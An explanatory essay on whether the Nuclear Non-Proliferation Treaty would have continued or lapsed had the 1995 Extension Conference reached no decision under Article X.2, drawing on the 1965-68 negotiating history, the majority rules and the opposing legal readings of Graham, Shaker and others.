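# Whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have lapsed had the 1995 Extension Conference failed to decide

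## What Article X.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty says and where it is silent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Some states wanted the treaty to be permanent and others wanted it to be limited, so the drafters included a compromise in the final 1968 text. Article X.2 required the parties to hold a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide how much longer it would run. The drafters did not specify what would happen if the conference met and made no decision.

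Governments and lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the conference failed to decide. Some held that the treaty would stay in force (the continuation reading), others that it would end (the lapse reading). Nobody had to settle the question, because the conference adopted indefinite extension without a vote on 11 May 1995 (1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting*, 1995).

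### The bargain and the parties

The NPT divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. In Articles II and III, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire such weapons and to accept safeguards (inspections and audits of nuclear material) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV and must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament under Article VI. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) provides the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation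 of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

George Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who had worked on the treaty, described this as a compromise in which states without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them while the nuclear states kept theirs "for the time being". That qualification is why the duration clause mattered so much. Non-nuclear states that thought disarmament was going too slowly had few ways to push for faster progress, and Bunn expected the 1995 vote to give them real bargaining leverage for the first time since joining.

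The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, after its three depositaries and forty other signatories had ratified it. The depositaries, which keep the treaty text and carry out its formal acts, were the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. By the spring of 1995 the treaty had 178 parties. All but three attended the conference in New York, according to *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005). Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided over the conference.

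### The clause, phrase by phrase

Article X.2 is two sentences long. It begins by requiring that "a conference shall be convened" once the treaty has been in force for 25 years, an anniversary that fell on 5 March 1995. It does not specify how close to that date the conference must be held or who must convene it.

Thomas Graham, then General Counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, tried to fill in both points in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, a 1989 commentary he wrote in his own name. He noted that parties to other arms control treaties had to hold review conferences every five years, and in practice held them no later than the end of the anniversary year. On that pattern, the NPT conference had to meet between 5 March 1995 and 4 March 1996, and it met within that period, from 17 April to 12 May 1995. Graham also inferred that the depositaries had to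 call the conference, by analogy with their role in calling other conferences under Article VIII, which seems reasonable.

The conference had to decide whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended "for an additional fixed period or periods". Bunn divided this into three choices. The first, indefinite extension, would continue the treaty with no end date, though each party would keep its right to withdraw. The second was an extension for one further period of stated length. The third, permitted by the plural "periods", was a succession of fixed periods, usually called a rolling extension when some mechanism links one period to the next.

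Bunn pointed out that the plural "periods" is odd. Two periods of 25 years, the second following the first without a further decision, would have the same result as one period of 50 years. If "periods" meant only that, the word would be redundant, and lawyers presume that treaty drafters do not include redundant words. Bunn looked in the negotiating record for another meaning.

The verb also differs between the options. Under the indefinite option the treaty would "continue in force", while under the other two it would "be extended". It is not obvious from the clause whether the drafters intended anything by this, and the English wording alone cannot settle the question because the Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts are equally authentic under Article XI. Under all three options, the treaty continues for some further time. Dhanapala and Rydell write that the parties met to decide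 how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it.

### How many states make a majority

The second sentence of the clause requires a decision by "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty". The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Rules of Procedure* (1995) define this as more than half of all states parties. There were 178 parties, so a decision needed the support of at least 90.

This is a stricter test than it looks. International conferences often decide by a majority of those "present and voting", and the same rules used that test for procedural matters: a state that abstained dropped out of the count. For the extension decision the count started from all 178 parties, whoever was in the room. An abstention therefore had the effect of a vote against, and so did an empty chair. The fewer states took part, the larger the share of them that had to agree:

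| Parties taking part | Votes needed | Share of those taking part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 178 (every party) | 90 | 50.6% |
| 175 (the number that attended) | 90 | 51.4% |
| 142 (about 80% of the parties) | 90 | 63.4% |
| 90 (the smallest number that could decide) | 90 | 100% |

The last row shows the quorum. For most business, a majority of the states taking part had to be present, but a decision under Article X.2 required the presence of a majority of all the parties. If only that minimum had been present, one dissenting state could have prevented a decision.

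Bunn had worried that absences could keep an option from winning a majority of all the parties. Writing when the treaty had 162 parties, he assumed it would have 170 by 1995, so a majority would be 86. He noted that no earlier NPT review conference or preparatory meeting had drawn as many as 80% of the members. He estimated that supporters of any one option would need about 120 pledges beforehand to feel safe. If 80% of those 120 states attended and voted as promised, the option would get 96 votes, or 56% of the membership. Almost every party attended the 1995 conference, so absence was a much smaller problem than he had feared. But states could still abstain, and an option with more votes than any other would still fail if it had fewer than 90.

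According to Kimball and Rydell's *The NPT in 1995* (2020), the parties felt that they should make such an important decision by consensus if possible, rather than by a bare majority, and their rules barred a vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts to reach consensus.

### What the drafters left out

The largest gap in Article X.2 is the lack of a no-decision default, a rule for what happens to the treaty if the conference decides nothing. The drafters could have closed this gap with one more sentence stating either that the treaty would continue or that it would end.

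They also gave the conference no option to end the treaty. Graham concluded that it had no such power, and quoted the same view from Mohammed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations and later wrote their history. But the treaty sets no minimum length for a "fixed period". Graham conceded that an extension of one week would technically satisfy the wording, though he thought it would go against the spirit of the provision. So on his account a majority could still set the treaty to end soon after the conference.

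Article X.2 also sets no maximum length for an extension period and no limit on the number of periods. In the years before 1995, Bunn discussed a single 25-year period, two such periods in a row, an open-ended series of them, and a two-year extension that some members of the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) had proposed to force progress on a nuclear test ban. All of these are compatible with the article's wording as far as length is concerned.

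Article X.2 sets a starting date for the conference but no deadline for its decision. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted its own timetable, under which proposals were due by 5 May, voting would start on 10 May if there was still no consensus, ballots would be repeated if necessary, and the conference would not close until it had reached a decision. These rules applied only to that conference and did not add to the treaty a deadline or a consequence for missing one.

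Article X.2 provides for "a conference" and does not authorise a second one, whether in 1997 or 2020. Bunn thought there was "a strong case" that a second extension conference would be illegal, which made the two-year proposal considerably riskier than its sponsors may have realised.

### Withdrawal, review and amendment

Three other provisions of the treaty come up again and again in the dispute over Article X.2.

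Under Article X.1, any party may leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and identify the events. Bunn presumed that the Security Council was to be notified so that it could act against the withdrawal if necessary. The right to withdraw has existed since 1970, belongs to each state separately, and does not depend on what any conference decides.

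Article VIII.3 deals with reviews. It required the parties to meet in Geneva five years after the treaty entered into force, to check whether they were carrying out its provisions and realising the purposes of its preamble. After that, a majority of them could call a further review conference every five years by submitting a proposal to the depositaries. Dhanapala and Rydell count final declarations in 1975 and 1985 and failures in 1980 and 1990. The failures were embarrassing, but they did not threaten the treaty's continuation, because a review conference has no say over duration. In 1995 the parties held the fifth review and the extension conference as one meeting, so the same delegates worked on both a review that could fail without legal effect and an extension decision where the effect of failure was in dispute.

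Amending the treaty under Articles VIII.1 and VIII.2 is much harder, and Dhanapala called the procedures "seemingly impossible". Any party may propose an amendment, which the depositaries circulate. If at least a third of the parties (60 out of 178) ask for a conference, the depositaries must call one. Approval takes a majority of all the parties, or 90 votes, as under Article X.2, but this majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the depositaries circulated the text. One nuclear-weapon state can therefore block an amendment that the other 177 parties want. An approved amendment takes effect only when a majority of the parties, again including all of those states, has ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify.

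Unlike an amendment under Article VIII, a decision under Article X.2 gives no party a veto and needs no ratification afterwards. Each party has one vote. Graham inferred from this difference that the conference could choose among the listed durations by simple majority, but could not attach new substantive conditions to the extension, because that would amount to amending the treaty. The same reasoning suggests that the parties would have had to use Article VIII, not a simple majority vote, to write the missing default into Article X.2.

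### The general law of treaties

Where a treaty leaves something open, lawyers turn to the general rules on how to read treaties and how treaties end. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980, sets out most of these rules. It does not strictly apply to the NPT, which dates from 1968, because Article 4 of the Convention limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. But Article 4 also preserves any rule that would bind states independently of the Convention, and many of the Convention's provisions restate customary international law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law). Graham treated the provisions on termination and withdrawal as custom, and noted that the United States had never joined the Convention but accepted many of its provisions on that basis.

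The main rule of interpretation, in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty. Interpretation must also take account of later agreements between the parties on the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement.

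Article 32 allows preparatory work, meaning the drafts and statements from the negotiation, as a supplementary aid to interpretation. A lawyer may always use it to confirm a meaning reached under the main rule, but may use it to determine the meaning only if the main rule leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can terminate only through its own provisions or the Convention's rules. Those rules include special grounds, such as a serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 54 covers the ordinary cases, in which a treaty may end under its own provisions or, at any time, by the consent of all the parties. For the NPT in 1995, ending the treaty by consent would have required the agreement of 178 states.

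## How the 25-year clause was negotiated, 1965 to 1968

The preparatory work on Article X.2 comes mostly from Geneva, where the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated the treaty. Both superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, and every draft they tabled before 1968 provided for this. They gave way in January 1968 because several American allies, especially Italy and West Germany, did not want to promise to forgo nuclear weapons for ever.

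### Drafts without an end date

The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, stated that the treaty "shall remain in force indefinitely". It included a right to withdraw in extraordinary events, in words much like those of the present Article X.1. The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 provided for "unlimited duration". Shaker (1980) noted in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that this matched the provision in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The two drafts differed more on the procedure for withdrawal. The Soviet draft only required a state to give the other parties three months' notice, while the American draft also required notice to the Security Council and a statement of the extraordinary events.

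On 24 August 1967 the co-chairmen tabled separate but identical drafts, which combined the Soviet sentence on duration with the American procedure for withdrawal. The drafts were incomplete because the co-chairmen still disagreed about safeguards, but they agreed on how long the treaty should last.

The identical drafts also provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working. The Soviets at first saw no need for a review but accepted it in exchange for an American concession on amendments, according to a declassified history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025). American officials hoped that the review would satisfy states that disliked the unlimited term. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, quotes a US background paper of February 1967 that predicted these states would object. According to the paper, American officials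 had already told some allies that the non-nuclear states could use the review to make the nuclear states show that the treaty was leading towards disarmament.

### Why the allies objected

The review did not satisfy them. Italy and Japan asked Washington for a right to withdraw if five years passed without progress towards nuclear disarmament. In February 1967 Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, and William Foster, the agency's director and chief negotiator, told the Italian ambassador that they could not negotiate this with the Soviets. Rusk said that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation.

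One worry was security, because West Germany and Italy relied on their alliance with the United States as a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own. Bunn points out that this alliance was not unlimited. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) adds that both governments worried that NATO might dissolve, and wanted to keep open the option of nuclear weapons under a joint European institution. If they renounced nuclear weapons permanently, they could lose American protection and still be bound by their promise. The withdrawal clause partly addressed this worry, since Rusk named the end of NATO as an event that could justify leaving the treaty.

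The pace of technology was another concern. In January 1967 Gunther Diehl, the planning director of the West German foreign ministry, told an American official that the treaty could make it harder for German industry to keep up. Switzerland argued more broadly, in an aide-mémoire (an informal diplomatic note) of 17 November 1967, that nuclear science was changing so quickly and unpredictably that an unlimited commitment was hardly conceivable. Roberto Caracciolo, the Italian representative, had told the ENDC in October that a treaty without a time limit would put future generations in an "iron corset", which might burst. The Italians also mentioned that some countries might have constitutional difficulties in signing one.

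Switzerland also argued in its note that non-nuclear states could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely" if the nuclear states failed to limit their own weapons. The American agency's history records the same feeling among the Germans, Japanese and Italians.

A time limit was a normal request. Onderco cites a study by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, which found that about half of all international security treaties have one, with an average term of five years. But the closest precedents favoured the co-chairmen, because neither the Partial Test Ban Treaty nor the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America had an end date.

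### Italy's renewable term

On 24 October 1967 Italy formally proposed replacing the sentence on unlimited duration. It later redrafted the proposal, and the wording that Graham and others quote comes from the ENDC's meeting of 23 November. Under that wording, the treaty would last "X years" and then continue automatically, for terms as long as the first, for every government that had not given six months' notice of withdrawal.

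Italy said it had left the number of years blank so that other delegations could give their views. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Italy wanted 15 or 20 years.

If the ENDC had adopted the Italian text with X set at 25, the first term would have ended in March 1995. A government that wanted to leave would have had to give notice by early September 1994, and every government that did nothing would have remained a party until 2020. There would have been no conference or vote, and the departure of some states would not have ended the treaty for the rest. The default under the proposal was therefore renewal, applied to each state separately.

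The proposal left the emergency withdrawal clause in place. Italy argued that an emergency withdrawal would be dramatic because other states might follow. It thought an ordinary exit at the end of a term would be the best way to induce the nuclear powers to disarm, since they would know in advance when the other parties could leave. Onderco describes the Italian exit as an escape clause for especially grave circumstances, but in Shaker's account of the debate, the emergency clause already in the draft served that purpose.

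The Swiss note of November 1967 instead proposed a treaty with a fixed term, at the end of which a review conference "would decide about its renewal". This is closer in form to Article X.2 than the Italian proposal is. It also suggests more strongly, though the Swiss did not say so explicitly, that the treaty would lapse if the conference made no decision, because a treaty concluded for a fixed period normally needs some act of renewal to continue.

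### The compromise of 18 January 1968

The United States was already discussing a similar conference with the Soviets in private. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States suggested between August and December 1967 that a special conference meet 25 years after the treaty came into force "to decide whether it should be extended". The Soviets gave no firm reply that year.

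The word "whether" supports the reading that the treaty would have lapsed, since a conference that can decide whether to extend a treaty can presumably decide not to. But a careful lawyer would not put much weight on it, because the phrase comes from an American official's later summary of the proposal, and the text that the co-chairmen eventually tabled uses "whether" only to introduce a choice between forms of continuation.

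They tabled that text on 18 January 1968, in a second pair of identical drafts, and it became Article X without change. Bunn, the American agency's general counsel during the negotiations, explains that the American and Soviet drafters took the idea of successive fixed periods from Italy but rejected letting individual states withdraw easily at the end of each period. The Soviets in particular had objected to easy withdrawal after the first term.

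The drafters allowed what Bunn calls "group withdrawal" instead of the individual exit. The parties could end the treaty for everyone, either by choosing a short extension in 1995 or by declining to renew it after one of the later periods. A state that wanted to leave on its own still had only the emergency clause.

The change also removed the default in the Italian proposal:

| Proposal | Term | Ordinary exit for one state | If nobody acts |
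| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US and Soviet drafts, 1965 and August 1967 | No end date | None | The treaty continues |
| Italian amendment, late 1967 | X years, repeated | At the end of each term, with six months' notice | The treaty continues for another term |
| Swiss suggestion, November 1967 | A definite period, then a conference on renewal | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Identical drafts, January 1968 | 25 years, then a conference on further duration | None | Not stated |

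The co-chairmen's earlier drafts and the Italian amendment would all have kept the treaty in force if the parties did nothing. The January text left the treaty's future to a collective decision and set no default if the parties failed to make one.

Nielsen and Simpson, drawing on earlier work by Bunn and two colleagues, describe the clause as a 25-year delay in deciding the treaty's duration, which the superpowers accepted to win over Italy and West Germany. Shaker suggests that the drafters may have chosen 25 years because the nuclear age was then barely 25 years old, and the next 25 years seemed likely to bring at least as much change.

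### Reactions to the 25 years

Several states found the period too long. Spain asked for 20 years because, after a review at five years, the treaty guaranteed no further conference for another 20, and the parties could adapt it during that time only by amendment. West Germany reportedly preferred five or ten years. At the United Nations in May 1968, Brazil and India complained that 25 years would legitimise the growth of the existing nuclear arsenals. Tanzania regretted that developing countries would stay technologically behind for 25 years. These complaints would make equal sense whether the governments regarded 25 years as the full length of the commitment or as its minimum.

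On 20 February 1968 Italy proposed a new amendment. It set the term at 25 years, with automatic renewal for all governments that had not given notice six months before "the successive dates of its expiry". This time Italy wanted each government to decide for itself whether to leave, instead of the conference that the co-chairmen had proposed.

Canada replied that the treaty already dealt adequately with withdrawal. It argued that under the Italian text, a state could leave after 25 years without taking part in the conference on renewal or explaining itself to the Security Council. The United States objected to letting states leave without giving a reason, and argued that regular reviews provided much of the flexibility Italy wanted. Rusk also wrote an agitated note to Amintore Fanfani, the Italian foreign minister, protesting that the United States had accommodated all of Italy's demands.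 The co-chairmen did not change the clause, but Italy still voted for the treaty.

### Three statements that both readings use

Supporters of the continuation reading and of the lapse reading can both cite what governments said about the clause in 1968. The statement closest to the drafting came on 18 January, when the co-chairmen tabled their text. The US representative told the ENDC that the conference would meet "to decide how much longer the treaty should continue".

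Asking how much longer a treaty should continue assumes that it will continue for some time, so the explanation is good evidence that the drafters did not mean the conference to end the treaty immediately. The American representative gave the explanation in open session, on behalf of both co-chairmen, to the delegations that had to decide whether to accept the clause.

It is much weaker evidence about a conference that decides nothing, because the representative was describing the decision he expected the parties to make, and the treaty might still have needed that decision to continue. He also told the ENDC that the co-chairmen had listened to states worried about a treaty with "no limit in time" and wanted to give the treaty a "life-span" long enough to support further disarmament. A supporter of the lapse reading could fairly ask what those states had gained if the treaty would continue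 indefinitely whenever the parties failed to agree.

Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, supported indefinite duration in March 1967. On 20 February 1968 its representative, Khallaf, told the ENDC that it would accept Article X.2 if the clause had general support and could not "in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" 25 years after it entered into force. Graham cites this statement to support the continuation reading.

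Khallaf's statement shows that, before the treaty opened for signature, Egypt had said it would not accept a treaty that might end after 25 years. The words "in any way" could cover both a vote to end the treaty and a lapse after a failed conference. But Khallaf was stating a condition, which he would hardly have needed to do if the text had been clear. Neither Graham nor Shaker, in his discussion of the treaty's duration, reports a reply from the co-chairmen. Without a reply, the statement is evidence only of Egypt's understanding.

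At the US Senate's ratification hearings, also in 1968, Senator Cooper asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union had opposed Article X, and on what grounds. The State Department answered that both had originally wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, listed their drafts, and quoted the American statement of 18 January, including the words "how much longer". The quotation is therefore not separate evidence from the statement itself.

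The answer proves that the US government gave the Senate this account of the clause while the Senate was considering the treaty. Graham also takes it to show that the American representative believed the conference could not terminate the treaty. That may well have been the representative's view, but it does not appear in the answer Graham reproduces. Cooper had not asked what would happen if the conference failed to decide, and the State Department did not volunteer an opinion. In any case, a government's explanation to its own legislature is weak evidence of what the other parties agreed to.

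Foster's testimony at arms control hearings the same year counts slightly against the continuation reading. He explained that the United States would have preferred unlimited duration, because "whenever there is a deadline there will be an incentive" for states to consider going nuclear once it has passed. If he was confident that the treaty would continue by default, it is not obvious what deadline he had in mind. He may have meant the end of a fixed-period extension, or the uncertainty before the conference.

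Scholars who studied the negotiations disagreed even about the powers of the conference. Shaker thought that it could not end the treaty. George Fischer, in a 1971 book that Graham quotes, wrote that the preparatory work showed that a majority could end it after 25 years, although he admitted that the text was ambiguous. Both were writing about what a majority could do, so their views do not settle what would happen if the conference had no majority.

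## Two readings of a failed conference: the treaty continues, or it lapses

By the late 1980s governments had started discussing the extension conference at the United Nations, and some spoke as if the treaty would end in 1995 unless the parties renewed it. Graham replied in his 1989 commentary that the treaty would stay in force if the conference failed, or even if it never met.

The opposite view appears mostly in speeches and passing remarks that give no legal argument for it, so anyone who wants to test it has to construct the argument from the wording of the clause and from what states had agreed to in 1968.

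### Graham's argument for continuation

Graham began with the three choices in Article X.2, all of which keep the treaty going. He concluded that the conference's task was to choose how much longer the treaty would last, and Dhanapala and Rydell later described it the same way. In his view, the clause was a challenge to the parties to agree on a length rather than a termination provision, and the 25 years fixed only the date of a meeting.

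A comparison that Graham did not make also supports the continuation reading, though not decisively. States that wanted the treaty to have a fixed term proposed one explicitly. Italy's amendment of February 1968, which Shaker reproduces, began by stating that the treaty "shall have a duration of 25 years". The co-chairmen rejected the amendment, and Article X.2 has no such sentence. However, the objections that Shaker records were to the easy exit for individual states, not to the opening sentence.

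Graham next argued that the conference could not end the treaty immediately, because the parties could take only the actions the treaty allowed.

This makes the lapse reading look odd. On Graham's account, the parties had no power to end the treaty immediately in 1995, even if all of them had attended and a large majority had wanted to. But if the treaty lapsed whenever the conference failed to decide, half the parties (89 of 178) could have ended it by abstaining or staying at home, because no option could then have reached the 90 votes it needed.

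Graham then turned to the negotiating record and wrote that no country in the negotiations had argued that the treaty would end after its first 25 years. He also relied on the Egyptian and American statements of 1968. Since nothing in the record indicated that a failed conference would end the treaty, he concluded that it would not.

There are two reasons for caution. Graham acknowledged taking his negotiating history from Shaker's book, so the two men are not independent sources on what delegations said. Graham also relied on the delegations' silence about a lapse, but apart from Egypt, which was stating a condition, he quoted none as saying that the treaty would survive a deadlock. The delegations argued at length about how long the treaty should last and how a state could leave it, but they seem to have given very little thought to what would happen if the conference failed to decide.

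Graham also argued from the treaty's purpose. If it had been designed to end unless the parties acted, they might have had to repeat all the political difficulties of the original negotiation. A government that knew the treaty might end on a certain date would also feel pressure to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons immediately afterwards. Bunn predicted much the same of a two-year extension. He expected some non-nuclear states to plan for weapons of their own in case the treaty ended and freed their rivals from its limits, and thought that many states with the necessary expertise might do this.

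That is a good reason to want the treaty to continue by default, but a weaker reason to think the drafters provided for it, because they plainly accepted some of the same danger. Graham agreed that the conference could choose a single fixed period and that the treaty would end when the period ran out, which would also have given governments a date to prepare for.

Graham still had to explain what the opponents of an unlimited treaty had gained from the compromise of 1968. He answered that they had gained the conference itself, where they could try to persuade a majority to choose a limited term. The supporters of a permanent treaty had gained the assurance that it would last at least a generation, and that they would not face its imminent end after 25 years. Graham thought the emergency withdrawal clause also partly addressed the opponents' worry about an unpredictable future, but he admitted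 that it had been in the drafts all along and so could not have been part of the compromise.

Graham concluded that if the parties boycotted the conference, or met and could not agree, the treaty would "continue indefinitely until the parties agree otherwise by majority vote". A vote for indefinite extension would have used the majority's power under Article X.2 and settled the question of duration. After a deadlock, on his account, the treaty would have had no end date, but a majority could still have set one later. He did not explain which meeting would have made that decision, given that the clause provides for only one conference. States unhappy about the pace of disarmament could presumably have kept demanding a vote for years.

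### Shaker's view of the conference's powers

Shaker, who later presided over the 1985 review conference, had reached part of this conclusion nine years before Graham. He wrote that the conference was "apparently not juridically entitled to terminate" the treaty and that its jurisdiction "appears to be limited" to choosing among the forms of extension. He added that a majority could still choose a fixed period with no further extension after it.

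Graham quoted this passage in support, and it does support him on what a majority could do. But Shaker did not discuss a deadlock in this passage, so it does not settle what would have happened without a majority. Suppose a club's committee can renew the lease on the club's premises but cannot cancel it. If the committee cannot agree on a renewal, the lease still runs out. Someone could accept everything Shaker wrote about the conference and still believe the treaty would have run out in the same way. The dispute is over whether the treaty resembled a lease with an end date.

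### "Expires in 1995"

On 9 June 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, the Prime Minister of India, addressed a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. Graham quotes him as proposing negotiations on a new treaty to replace the NPT, "which expires in 1995". The new treaty would have required the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their nuclear weapons by 2010 and the other states not to acquire any. India had never joined the NPT, so Gandhi's remark is not evidence of how the parties understood the treaty.

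Nigeria was a party to the treaty, so its statement counts for more. On 20 October 1988 its representative told the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, that states which had given up nuclear weapons needed legally binding assurances that nobody would use or threaten to use such weapons against them. Nigeria wanted an additional protocol to the NPT to provide these assurances. The representative warned that until there was one, some of these states might see no incentive to endorse extending the treaty "when it expires in 1995".

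This comes close to the lapse reading. Nigeria treated extension as something states had to endorse, and assumed the treaty would otherwise expire at the end of its term. But the remark was one clause in a speech about security assurances, and neither Nigeria nor India gave a legal argument in the passages Graham reproduces. Graham dismissed such references as "casual and incorrect", and "casual" seems fair.

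Like the treaty's critics, Bunn, who wanted a long extension, warned in 1994 that the bargain between the nuclear and non-nuclear states "would be lost" if the parties did not extend the treaty. He may well have known the contrary argument, since he thanked Graham, among others, for comments on earlier versions of the paper, but he did not discuss it. Elsewhere in the paper he considered that the conference might have to recess while governments negotiated a test ban, and he did not suggest that the treaty would lapse in the meantime. Neither remark shows that he had worked out a legal position.

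In *The Nonproliferation Treaty and the "New World Order"*, a student note in an American law journal, Sutter (1993) wrote that the treaty faced "either extinction or extension" in 1995. He also wrote that a majority could "simply terminate it", citing only the treaty, which lists no such option. He said some Third World states wanted the treaty to expire automatically, but his source was Graham's article, so he added no new evidence about those states. He reported Graham's opposing view in a footnote and did not answer it.

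This habit continued after the conference. The abstract of Carroll's *NPT Review* (2000), an American commentary, says the treaty was "due to expire" on its 25th anniversary in April 1995, but the anniversary was in March and the conference opened in April. Since people who wanted the treaty to survive used "expire" so loosely, Gandhi and the Nigerian representative may not have meant it as a precise legal claim.

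The preparations for the conference also did not call for a ruling on whether the treaty would lapse without a decision. In September 1994 the chair of the third preparatory meeting asked South Africa for a legal analysis of the ways to extend the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. In January 1995 South Africa presented its opinion, the *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT*, dated 27 December 1994. The request, as the Arms Control Association describes it, concerned the options open to a conference that did decide.

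The lapse reading therefore appears mainly in political statements and in passing remarks by people writing about other subjects. This is a reason to doubt that many governments had thought it through, but it does not make the reading wrong, and there is a respectable legal argument for it.

### The legal argument for lapse

The textual case for lapse starts with the words "extended" and "additional". To extend an arrangement for a period normally implies that it would otherwise stop. An "additional fixed period" has to be additional to something, most obviously the 25 years the treaty would already have run, which suggests that those 25 years were themselves a fixed period.

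Graham's own account supports the lapse reading here. He agreed that if the conference chose one further fixed period, the treaty would end when that period did, without a vote. He also wrote that the treaty had "entered into force in 1970 for a twenty-five year period". A supporter of the lapse reading can ask why the original period should work differently from the additional one. This is probably the best textual argument for lapse. Its weakness is that the other option in the clause is for the treaty to "continue in force indefinitely", which fits a treaty that is not about to stop.

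Shaker's wording also fits the view that the treaty would have lapsed better than the view that it would have continued. He opened his discussion by stating that the treaty prescribed "an initial duration of twenty-five years". In summing up, he listed an "initial limited duration" among the things that would allow the treaty to adapt to changing circumstances, alongside amendments, review conferences and withdrawal. If the treaty was going to continue whether or not the parties acted, its duration was not limited in any ordinary sense. Shaker was describing the treaty in general terms and was not giving an opinion on a deadlock, but he is the authority Graham relied on most in arguing the opposite view.

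The stronger part of the case for lapse rests on consent. A treaty binds a state because the state has agreed to it. On the lapse reading, a state that joined the NPT agreed to be bound for 25 years and to accept whatever further duration a majority of the parties chose, even an indefinite one that it had voted against. If no majority formed, there would be no decision for it to accept, and nothing else it had agreed to would keep it bound.

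Bunn reported that early surveys by Canada and the United States had found about 80 parties in favour of indefinite extension. Suppose that in 1995 80 parties had voted for it, 60 had voted for a series of 25-year periods, and 38 had abstained or stayed away. No option would have reached the 90 votes needed for a majority. On Graham's reading, the treaty would then have continued with no end date, so the 80 would have had most of what they wanted without winning the vote. The 60 would have been bound by an open-ended treaty that they had voted against and that no majority had approved. A supporter of the lapse reading would say that this gives one option an advantage that Article X.2 does not mention.

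But the lapse reading has an awkward result in this example. Of the 178 parties, 140 had voted to keep the treaty in some form, and they would have lost it because they disagreed about the form.

The consent argument does fit the reason for the clause. Nielsen and Simpson note that the drafters had Italy and West Germany particularly in mind. Those governments had refused an unlimited treaty in 1967, and they would have gained rather little from a conference if its failure gave them one anyway.

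Supporters of the lapse reading can also answer Graham's argument about the conference's powers. They can agree that the conference had no power to end the treaty, but argue that the drafters had no reason to grant one. If the treaty would lapse unless extended, the conference needed only a choice of extensions, which is what Article X.2 provides.

The two sides can agree about almost everything the conference was allowed to do, but they disagree about the treaty's status when the conference opened. For Graham, the treaty had no end date and would continue until a majority set one. On the lapse reading, it was due to expire unless a majority renewed it. Each side can then ask the other for wording that supports its reading. Graham found nothing to show that the treaty would end, and his opponents can reply that nothing shows a state agreed to stay bound.

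### When the treaty would have lapsed

Anyone who argues that the treaty would have lapsed also has to say when. The 25 years cannot have been a strict limit, because the treaty would then have expired on 5 March 1995, 43 days before the conference opened on 17 April. Article X.2 calls for the conference 25 years after entry into force, and the parties could hardly decide that a treaty that had already ended should "continue in force".

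A more careful version is that the treaty stayed in force during the conference and would have lapsed if the conference had closed without a decision. This fits the timetable but makes the argument less simple, because the clause does not mention a grace period and supporters have to infer one from the requirement to hold a conference.

The inference is harder to draw if the conference never closes or never meets. Graham estimated that the depositaries could properly have convened it as late as 4 March 1996. If most parties had stayed away, a supporter of the lapse reading would have had to choose whether the treaty lapsed on the anniversary, at the end of that year, or on the day everyone gave up. Such uncertainty is bad in a treaty that bans the acquisition of nuclear weapons, because a state could think itself free of its promise while its neighbour thought it still bound.

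The continuation reading has no such problem, as the treaty simply stays in force on every date. The practical differences between the readings are these:

| Event | Continuation reading | Lapse reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conference meets | The treaty stays in force until a majority decides otherwise | The treaty ends, on a date that is open to argument |
| The conference closes with no majority | The treaty stays in force until a majority decides otherwise | The treaty ends, most plausibly when the conference closes |
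| A majority chooses one further fixed period | The treaty ends when the period runs out | The treaty ends when the period runs out |
| A majority wants to end the treaty at once | It has no power to do so | It can refuse to extend the treaty |

### Fischer's view, and Graham's answer

Graham wrote that he knew of no authority directly opposed to him. In a footnote, he discussed the writer who came closest to opposing him, George Fischer (Sutter cites him as Georges Fischer). Fischer had read the preparatory work as allowing a majority to end the treaty after 25 years.

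Graham answered that this was consistent with his view. He agreed that a majority could end the treaty after 25 years by extending it for one more fixed period and letting that period run out. But he said it did not follow that a majority could end the treaty at the conference itself, or that the treaty would end if the parties did nothing.

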